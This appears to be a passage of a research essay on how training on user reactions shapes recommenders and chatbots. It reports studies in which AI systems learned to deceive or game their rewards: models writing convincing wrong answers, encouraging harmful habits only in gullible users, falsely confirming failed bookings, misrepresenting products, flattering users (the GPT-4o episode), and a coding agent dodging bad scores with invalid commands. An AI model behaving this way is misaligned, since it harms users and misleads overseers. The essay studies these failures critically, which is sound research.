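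On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. In a ten-day experiment on X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar reduction of 2.1 degrees after moving hostile political posts down the feed. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

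If engagement ranking strongly affected people's political feelings, several months of a different ranking should probably have changed them more than this. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and other people were still writing posts for the platforms' usual algorithms, so the experiment may understate the effect a platform could have.

The effects on use were also small. Stray and colleagues found that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's own ranking therefore doesn't seem to maximise the time desktop users spend there. It may have been stuck at a local optimum, or its score may give more weight to replies and other reactions than to time.

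### The bedtime campaign

In spring 2022, the Chinese video app tried to get its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling people that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

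The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign week, people in the first group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Only about 18% of them had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so the effect on those who received one must have been much larger. The bonus ended after a week, but eight weeks later night use was still 3.6% higher.

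According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content to detect that they liked it. The recommender learned from the new reactions that the reminders produced. After the campaign, it recommended more videos in categories that celebrity fans also tended to watch, such as games and anime. Time spent watching live streams, whose ranking the campaign didn't change, stayed the same.

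The researchers inferred this mechanism from usage data because they couldn't inspect the recommender's internal profiles. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games in people's feeds rose by about 4%, from roughly 3.9% to 4.1%, while the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%. This is hard to explain if the system had discovered a hidden taste for celebrities. People may watch more games at night, in which case staying up later would itself have changed the mix of recommendations.

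Whatever the exact mechanism, nobody at the platform had to plan this outcome. It is less clear whether the recommender manipulated anyone. Luo and colleagues interpret the result as better matching between users and videos, which would mean people got more of what they already liked. But much of the extra viewing happened in the middle of the night, and the study didn't measure whether people were glad of it the next morning. The recommender's logs would look the same whether a viewer was happily watching on a night off or wishing she could stop.

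### What platform data could settle

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The newer experiments don't settle this, partly because a feed can become more engaging when the recommender learns more about its users or when the users themselves change. Either could explain why, after the bedtime campaign, people were more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category.

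A platform could test whether its recommender changes users by randomly assigning new users to a short-horizon recommender, a long-horizon one or random recommendations for several months, then showing everyone the same randomly chosen videos for a week. If the groups reacted differently to identical videos, the recommenders must have changed the users. Carroll and colleagues propose random recommendations as a rough baseline for how preferences would develop without a recommender's influence. The platform should also ask people what they want to watch and whether they are happy with how their tastes have changed, because a new passion and a compulsion can produce the same clicks.

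A difference between the groups could still be a side effect. The case for tampering would be stronger if the long-horizon recommender changed people more than the short-horizon one did, and in ways that made them easier to engage. The platform could then apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition directly by training one recommender on simulated users whose preferences respond to recommendations and another on ones whose preferences don't, and comparing what the two recommend.

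Those simulated users would need to resemble real ones. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on records of what people saw and chose, and they point out that the model is more likely to predict a new recommender's effects if the records come from many different recommenders. They tested the model only on artificial users, and it predicted fairly well how their preferences would develop under random recommendations. Platforms already have such records from years of A/B tests. Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but they can't change the reward a company trains its recommender on, so they would need the platform's cooperation to run the most informative comparison.

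## What do language models learn from training on people's reactions?

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing videos and posts, a chatbot writes its own messages. Training it on people's reactions can therefore change what it says, including whether it tells the truth. An early warning came from a simulated robot that learned from human judgements.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which came closer to the goal (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements, made in less than an hour. Another robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be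 grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

When the robot put its hand in front of an object, the pose looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, so the evaluators approved of it. This is functional deception in the same sense as the orchid's scent. The robot didn't need to know that people were watching a flat picture.

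### How approval becomes a reward

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. They first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train it on examples of good responses. In the last stage, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them using several reward signals and updates the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely.

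People can't rate responses as fast as training needs ratings, so a second network, called a reward model, usually stands in for them. It gives each response a score r. If people compared two responses, A and B, a standard formula turns the difference in scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. Thumbs-up ratings don't come in pairs, so the reward model can instead learn to predict how likely a response is to get a thumbs-up.

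A reward model is a behavioural model of the raters, but it is separate from the chatbot, which receives only the score. After training, developers usually discard the reward model or keep it for testing.

Training often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With this penalty, the best possible policy gives each response y to a prompt x a probability of

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

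where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model can either admit a mistake or hide it, and at first hides it once in 1,000 times. If hiding it earns one more point and β is 0.1, the odds of hiding it grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The probability rises from 0.1% to about 96%. A response that the original model would never give stays at zero. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it also works mainly by making responses more common that the model already gives now and then.

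A language model is a less clean case of manipulation through feedback than an orchid, because it has already learned from sales pitches, excuses, love letters and advice columns before anyone rates its responses. It can already produce a plausible lie when training on ratings begins, so the ratings only have to make that lie more frequent.

### Answers that look right

Evaluators can reward only what looks right to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when what looks right differs from what is right. In their first task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the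 other from visitors' comparisons of responses from two models on the website Chatbot Arena.

In the second task, a model of the same size wrote short programs. The researchers had no large set of human ratings of these programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

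The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the coding task. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after training.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong responses that evaluators approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
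| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct responses barely changed. With the first reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

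The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing after training. The trained model also selected misleading passages from the text and was less likely to contradict itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one example, the evaluators approved a wrong program from the trained model that passed only 27% of the full set of tests, but immediately caught a wrong program from the original model that passed 58%.

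The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy. But three minutes is very little time to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words, and their error rate on the reading task was above 40% even before training. People with an hour would probably have caught more errors, but someone who clicks a thumbs-up on a chatbot's response may well have spent less than three minutes checking it.

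The programming result is also less direct evidence about human feedback, because the reward came from tests rather than people. Still, the tests predicted the evaluators' judgements almost as well as one evaluator's judgements predicted another's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people much less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, since the rest of the training was the same.

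### Training on simulated users

Users judge responses to their own questions and may want to be told they are right, while hired evaluators usually judge responses to other people's questions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns from user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They call feedback *gameable* if harmful behaviour can make it more positive.

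The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer, Meta, had already trained to be safe. The users were simulated. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and a third played the user, rating each response from 1 to 10. The conversations took place in four environments:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user described a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and wanted encouragement to continue.
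- In *booking-assistance*, a user asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.
- In *action-advice*, a user was unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and rated the conversation after deciding.
- In *political-questions*, a user asked about a political topic in a way that revealed his own opinion.

In each round, the chatbot held many conversations. Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth as if the user had given a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if the user had given a thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then updated the chatbot to make responses like those in the top group more likely and responses like those in the bottom group less likely. They repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising. Nobody showed the chatbot how to manipulate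 anyone. Its responses varied because a language model picks its words with some randomness.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four environments. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In action-advice, the chatbot left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and many more users went ahead with them. In political-questions, it had often agreed with users from the start and came to agree with even the most extreme views.

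In the booking-assistance task, the chatbot learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Users rated it badly if it mentioned the error and well if it confirmed the trip, and the conversation ended before they could find out that they had no ticket. Sometimes it avoided the bad rating by carrying on as if it hadn't tried to book yet, or by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

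### When one user in fifty is gullible

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction probably don't want it to encourage the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits, and their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred good advice, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

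Some made-up ratings show how this can raise a chatbot's average rating. Suppose one user in fifty is gameable and rates encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and good advice 8. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 7.94, one that encourages everyone averages 2.14, and one that encourages only the gameable users averages 8.02. Harming those users raises the average by only 0.08, so a developer who watches the average would hardly notice the change. Training still reinforces the harmful behavior, because the update rule compares responses in similar situations and the notes make gameable users' situations different from everyone else's.

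The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it did when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful at first. An association between red and a high rating is enough to produce this behaviour, whether or not it counts as a model of the user.

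In another version, the two groups opened their conversations identically, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others. A chatbot that is rewarded for guessing which users are gameable will also harm some people who would have preferred good advice.

### The reasons the chatbot gave

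Williams and colleagues also had a chatbot write out its reasoning, hidden from the user, before it answered. The chatbot had been trained on a therapy population in which 10% of users were gameable. Its reasoning almost always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's own well-being, even when that required misreading the user's situation. The reasoning often treated deception as acceptable if it supposedly benefited the user, and in rare cases it included an openly harmful motive.

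The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. The training included no written reasoning, so it didn't directly reward these justifications. But a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. Perhaps the chatbot would have given the encouraging answer anyway, and produced a respectable reason because its earlier safety training had taught it to sound caring.

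### Two attempts at a remedy

The first remedy was to mix in safety data, which consists of pairs of responses with the less harmful one marked as better. In therapy-talk this helped only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. The safety examples covered other situations, while the simulated users kept rewarding encouragement in this one. The safety data did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. But the harmful training had barely changed those scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the model was already safe and that the safety data made it slightly safer.

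The second remedy was to have another language model judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best or worked everywhere.

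In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that the judge let through. A mildly encouraging response can be acceptable on its own, but if the most encouraging acceptable response is selected in every round, the chatbot's typical response keeps getting more encouraging.

In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely confirming bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. The judge often failed to recognise this as a problem, even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions explained that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. Similarly, the simulated runner learned to resist one trick and then lost to an opponent that had found another. Talking people out of booking may be worse for them in one respect, because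 they will eventually discover a false confirmation but may never learn that the chatbot had a reason to discourage a trip.

### How far the simulation carries

These results depend on the simulated users and the design of the scenarios. A language model playing a gullible person may reward things that a real gullible person would not. The booking tool failed every time, and in action-advice the risky choice was always enjoyable. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show what could happen in plausible settings, not estimate how often it does.

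The chatbot was small even for 2024, and companies now use far more capable models. The same behaviour also appeared in three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, although the researchers put less effort into tuning the training of these models. The behaviour is therefore probably not a quirk of one model. These results don't show whether a current model would learn these tricks more easily because it is better at reading people, or less easily because its safety training is more thorough.

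The experiments also provide little evidence about long-horizon optimization, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and the extra length didn't noticeably increase the harm. The chatbot learned to exploit what users already wanted to hear, but the experiments don't show that it learned to change users over time, as the simulated news recommender did.

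### Winning over an audience

A language model can be trained on whether its messages lead people to buy a product or vote for a candidate, even if nobody rates the messages. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people with different biographies said which they preferred and why. The model was then trained on the version that the majority chose.

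In a variant of the training called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. After this training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the original model 55.9% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

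Misrepresentation rose by 14% in relative terms, but this amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Most of the trained model's wins must therefore have come from something other than false claims. Real people also chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the simulated audience was a reasonable guide to what people like in a sales pitch, but it doesn't show that people liked the false parts.

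The other results vary a lot by model and task. Training with text feedback raised Qwen's win rate on social media by 7.5 points, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The same training raised Llama's win rate there by 2.4 points, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In sales, Qwen's win rate barely rose, but it misrepresented products slightly more often. Harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, so training to win an audience seems to encourage it.

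Learning to predict the audience's thoughts made little difference in sales, where Llama gained 6.3 points without it and 5.9 points with it. It helped somewhat more in elections and on social media, though Llama again did slightly worse with it on social media.

### Feedback without retraining

A system can optimise for reactions even if nobody updates the model. Alexander Pan and colleagues described this in 2024 as *in-context reward hacking*. Their example was a language model that a company uses to increase engagement on Twitter. If the model sees its earlier tweets and how people responded, it can write a more provocative version of whatever did well. Engagement rises over several rounds, and so does toxicity. The model's parameters stay the same, but its tweets change because it can draw on the record of earlier ones.

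This is still feedback optimization, but it may need far fewer trials than the email program did. That program could produce a threat only through random splicing, while a language model that reads "the angry one got more replies" can use what it has already learned about anger. Testing before release may also miss the problem, because the provocative tweets appear only after people have started to respond.

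Another way to use feedback without retraining the chatbot is to choose among several replies it writes. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained a reward model on past conversations. The simplest version predicted whether the user would answer a reply at all. The chatbot wrote several candidates, four in the first tests, and the app ranked them by score and sent the top one, much as a recommender system ranks videos.

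In tests with real users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and the number of people still returning to the app later rose by more than 30%. The chatbot was based on a 6-billion-parameter model, and some of the reward models that ranked its replies were far smaller. A small system can hold people's attention if it can learn from millions of conversations.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they are enjoying themselves. That is often true, but the researchers labeled the last reply before a user left as a failure, whatever the reason for leaving. If a chatbot persuaded a tired user to go to bed, that good advice would be labeled a failure. The study measured how long people talked and whether they returned, but not whether they were glad they had.

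### Hearts and goodbyes

Training on a different score can produce the opposite behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's AI assistant to attract more "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

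When training gave love reactions a weight of 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the rate of love reactions rose by 28% in a test with real users. The chatbot became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said goodbye too often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. It asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

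People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on these reactions taught the model to say goodbye in mid-conversation. This habit exploits a pattern in people's reactions, but calling it manipulation would be an overstatement, since it probably annoyed people more than it influenced them. A developer who rewarded long conversations would have trained the habit away.

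Such tricks can be hard to predict because they depend on details of the scoring. The software company Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, on live interactions with programmers. At first, the company discarded any example in which the agent tried to use a tool with an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which programmers probably took as a sign that it was being careful.

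### What a test with real users can catch

Meta has since used engagement to train chatbots on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Hired annotators compared responses by how engaging they were, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The team also predicted whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to select training examples. They then tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week.

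Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how widely people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users used them. Some of the changes behind these gains seem harmless or welcome. The chatbots followed their characters' instructions better, lectured people less and refused fewer reasonable requests. The published measurements don't cover whether the chatbots flattered users or made them dependent, so we can't use them to work out how much of the gain came from either.

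Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a win rate well above the usual range. But real users were no more likely to engage, and those who did engaged 2.9% less. Its use of emojis had also risen sharply. Training had produced responses that scored well with the reward model without appealing to people. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

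A test with real users is good at revealing where a reward model mispredicted people's reactions, but it can't detect a response that raises engagement by exploiting users. If flattery makes people talk for longer, a flattering version of the model will score better than an honest one, and the company will release it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce this behaviour, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

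OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it hasn't shown how the model would have behaved without the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which may have added to the problem in some cases. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

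Tests before release had gone well, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI required for a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

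The episode is the best-known case of a widely used chatbot becoming more sycophantic after training on user feedback. It fits the simulated experiments fairly well, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rewarded agreement and the tests didn't detect the sycophancy. But many people recognised the flattery within days, so this was a crude form of manipulation at best. A chatbot that flattered only the users who liked it would have caused fewer complaints.

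### Do real users reward harmful conversations?

The simulated experiments matter in practice only if some real people give gameable feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers evidence from thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general, and this held for every subject they discussed.

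The ratings apply to whole conversations, so we can't tell from them whether the same users would have preferred a response without that potential. The users might have been rating the chatbot's warmth or its help with something else. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward such conversations whatever the users had in mind.

The study also looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened. Users gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when they had acted on the chatbot's influence or let it distort their value judgements, but more often than average when they had come to hold distorted beliefs. A person who regrets sending a message can blame the chatbot, but a person who has accepted a false belief doesn't know it is false. Waiting longer before asking for a rating might therefore help with harms that users come to regret, but do little about false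 beliefs.

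## Does successful trial and error build a model of the target anyway?

A chatbot that learns to encourage only its gullible users has picked up information about them that nobody gave it. Some researchers have tried to prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. If that holds for manipulation, a machine could learn theory of mind from practice, which would answer kalla724's question from 2012. The best of these proofs are sound, but they assume an agent that copes with many goals or many changes, so they don't cover a manipulator with one trick and one kind of target.

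### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that controlling a complex system requires building a model of it. They had in mind both air traffic control and the brain, which they thought must learn by forming models of its surroundings. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the bird and the gun are the system, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

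They measured success by how predictable the outcome is, using entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy H(Z) is 1 bit for a hunter who hits half the time, 0.47 bits for one who hits 90% of the time, and zero for one who always hits. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same system state with the same action. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

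To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. It could lower the entropy by shifting towards whichever outcome is already more common overall, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still alternate between actions that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest one always takes the same action in that state.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so the regulator never has to infer it. Their definition of a model also allows a regulator that ignores the system's state. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A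 putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of where the hole is.

By the same definition, a timer that blinks a red light every morning could count as a model of Steve. So could a fundraiser who insults Steve every morning and never gets a donation, because low entropy only requires a predictable outcome, not a good one. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, but set those aside as unnecessarily complex.

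Wentworth also proved a version in which the regulator does need a model. For example, a saleswoman might talk to a customer in the morning and learn only in the afternoon what she has to sell him. She wants to make the best possible pitch while remembering as little as possible. The product could be almost anything, so every difference in what she might have learned about him matters for at least one product. Her memory must then be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for what he is like, given what she heard. If she sold only umbrellas, she would only need to remember which pitch to use.

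### Agents that can adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start from an agent's ability to cope with change. The agent's reward depends on its decision and on a set of variables in its environment. Someone changes the environment by fixing one of these variables, by altering it according to a rule that ignores the others, or by choosing among such changes at random. The agent receives a description of the change but can't practise under the new conditions. Its *regret* is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible.

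Suppose its regret stays below some bound δ for every such change. Richens and Everitt proved that its policies then contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that influence the reward, including which variables affect which. The errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model is exact at δ = 0. The result holds for almost all decision problems in which the best choice depends on the environment, and the exceptions require finely tuned probabilities.

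In Steve's case, the agent would have to raise nearly as much money as possible, without practicing first, after his priest explains that God does not use lamps, after Steve loses his faith, and after every other change to anything that affects his giving. Such an agent must have learned how Steve's beliefs and desires lead him to give, because they are among the variables that influence its reward.

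As stated, though, the theorem doesn't cover manipulation, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Blinking a light at Steve is useful only because it affects him. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a similar result without that assumption.

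### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) require a different ability, which is to act on a goal the agent is given. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent sees the state completely and has at least two actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences.

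Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. If n is greater than 1, anyone who can query the agent's policy can work out P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals. For example, the goals might be to blink the light on 100 mornings and get either at most 10 donations or more than 10. A competent agent will choose whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. The researcher then raises the number from 10 to 11, 12 and so on. If the agent changes its choice at around 50, it is acting as though Steve gives half the time.

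With n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 5.3 percentage points if Steve really gives half the time. If he gives 1% of the time, the error can be about 1 point, which is as large as the probability itself, so a competent agent can be quite wrong about rare responses.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

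This theorem is strong evidence that a very general agent could not rely on habits alone. But it guarantees only a behavioural model. It would not usually cover a person's beliefs, because it requires the agent to observe the states completely.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the argument to agents that see only part of their environment, choose partly at random and do well only on average. Such an agent has to remember enough to tell apart histories that call for different predictions. For example, a chatbot that reliably predicts how users will react to hospital jokes needs to keep track of which users have mentioned a sick relative. This memory is closer to a representation of a person's state of mind, but it needs to include only the distinctions that change the agent's predictions.

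### One target and one trick

None of these theorems covers a policy fitted to one unchanging target for one purpose. The blocker that learned to win by lying down faced a runner that never changed. It had a single goal and didn't take goals as an input, so nobody could offer it a choice of goals. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

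A policy with a short horizon may also succeed without encoding a model of the target. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only outcomes that must occur immediately after its first action, even an optimal policy puts no useful limits on the probabilities of those outcomes. If a recommender that optimises for the next click shows a man car crashes instead of cookery, we can infer at most that he is more likely to click on the crashes, not how likely he is to click on either. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of one or two turns were close to this case.

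Even a policy with a single goal contains some information about its environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an optimal policy contains n log m bits of it, where n is here the number of states in the environment and m is the number of actions available in each. That is 2 bits for two kinds of user and two possible replies, and 2,000 bits for 1,000 situations and four replies. This information is an implicit model, but it may be only a list of which reply to give in each situation.

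A policy that doesn't meet the theorems' conditions may still have a model, because the theorems prove only that a model is unavoidable under those conditions. Chatbots also come much closer to meeting them than orchids do, because companies train the same network on many tasks for many kinds of user. But it is a lot to expect a real system to have low regret across every goal or change that the theorems cover.

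### Flattering one user in fifty

A simple example shows how little information a reward may require. Suppose flattery earns a chatbot +1 from the 2% of users who are susceptible to it and −1 from everyone else, while a neutral reply always earns 0. If the chatbot flatters a share h of the susceptible users and a share f of the others, its average reward is

0.02h − 0.98f

| Share of susceptible users flattered | Share of other users flattered | Average reward |
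| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | −0.96 |
| 90% | 1% | +0.0082 |
| 90% | 2% | −0.0016 |
| 10% | 0.1% | +0.0010 |

Flattering everyone produces a large net loss, but flattering only users who show some cue can produce a net gain. If 90% of susceptible users show the cue, the gain disappears once more than about 1.8% of other users show it too. More generally, the cue has to be over 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the others, because there are 49 others for each susceptible user. In the last row, the cue misses most susceptible users but still produces a net gain, because so few of the others show it.

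This standard is hard to meet. One chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the rest. With the payoffs used here, acting on a cue that rough would produce a net gain only if more than 21% of users were susceptible.

The average gain of 0.0082 comes from a small share of conversations. About 65% of users who show the cue in the third row are susceptible, so flattering users with that cue gains about 0.29 per reply. By the standards of the email test, about 80 flattering replies to these users would be enough to distinguish that gain from zero. Finding the cue is harder. Flattery loses in almost all conversations at first, so training makes it rarer, until the chatbot has few chances to discover who likes it.

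Training therefore rewards detecting a cue, which is much simpler than representing a mind. The cue could be that a user likes red, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, or often uses exclamation marks. The chatbot would earn the same reward if it represented these users as lonely and eager for approval.

Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem suggests when trial and error might produce a fuller model of the user. If the chatbot only has to decide whether to flatter each user, one bit per user is enough. If it must also sell them things, calm them down and guess what they will ask next, one good estimate of what each user is like could replace a separate list of cues for each task.

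### Looking inside language models

Researchers can look for such estimates with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. Richens and Everitt describe a case in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the position of the pieces from the network's activity. When the researchers edited this internal representation of the board, the model's predictions changed to fit the edited position, even when the position was unlike any in its training. This is good evidence that the model was using the information to make its predictions.

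Similar work has looked for models of people. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that an open chatbot attributed to its user. Changing the internal activity that corresponded to these attributes changed the chatbot's answers. In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how a language model tracks characters' beliefs in short stories where one character may not see what another does. They found internal signals for who could see whom, and intervened on them to trace how the model used them to answer questions about each character's beliefs.

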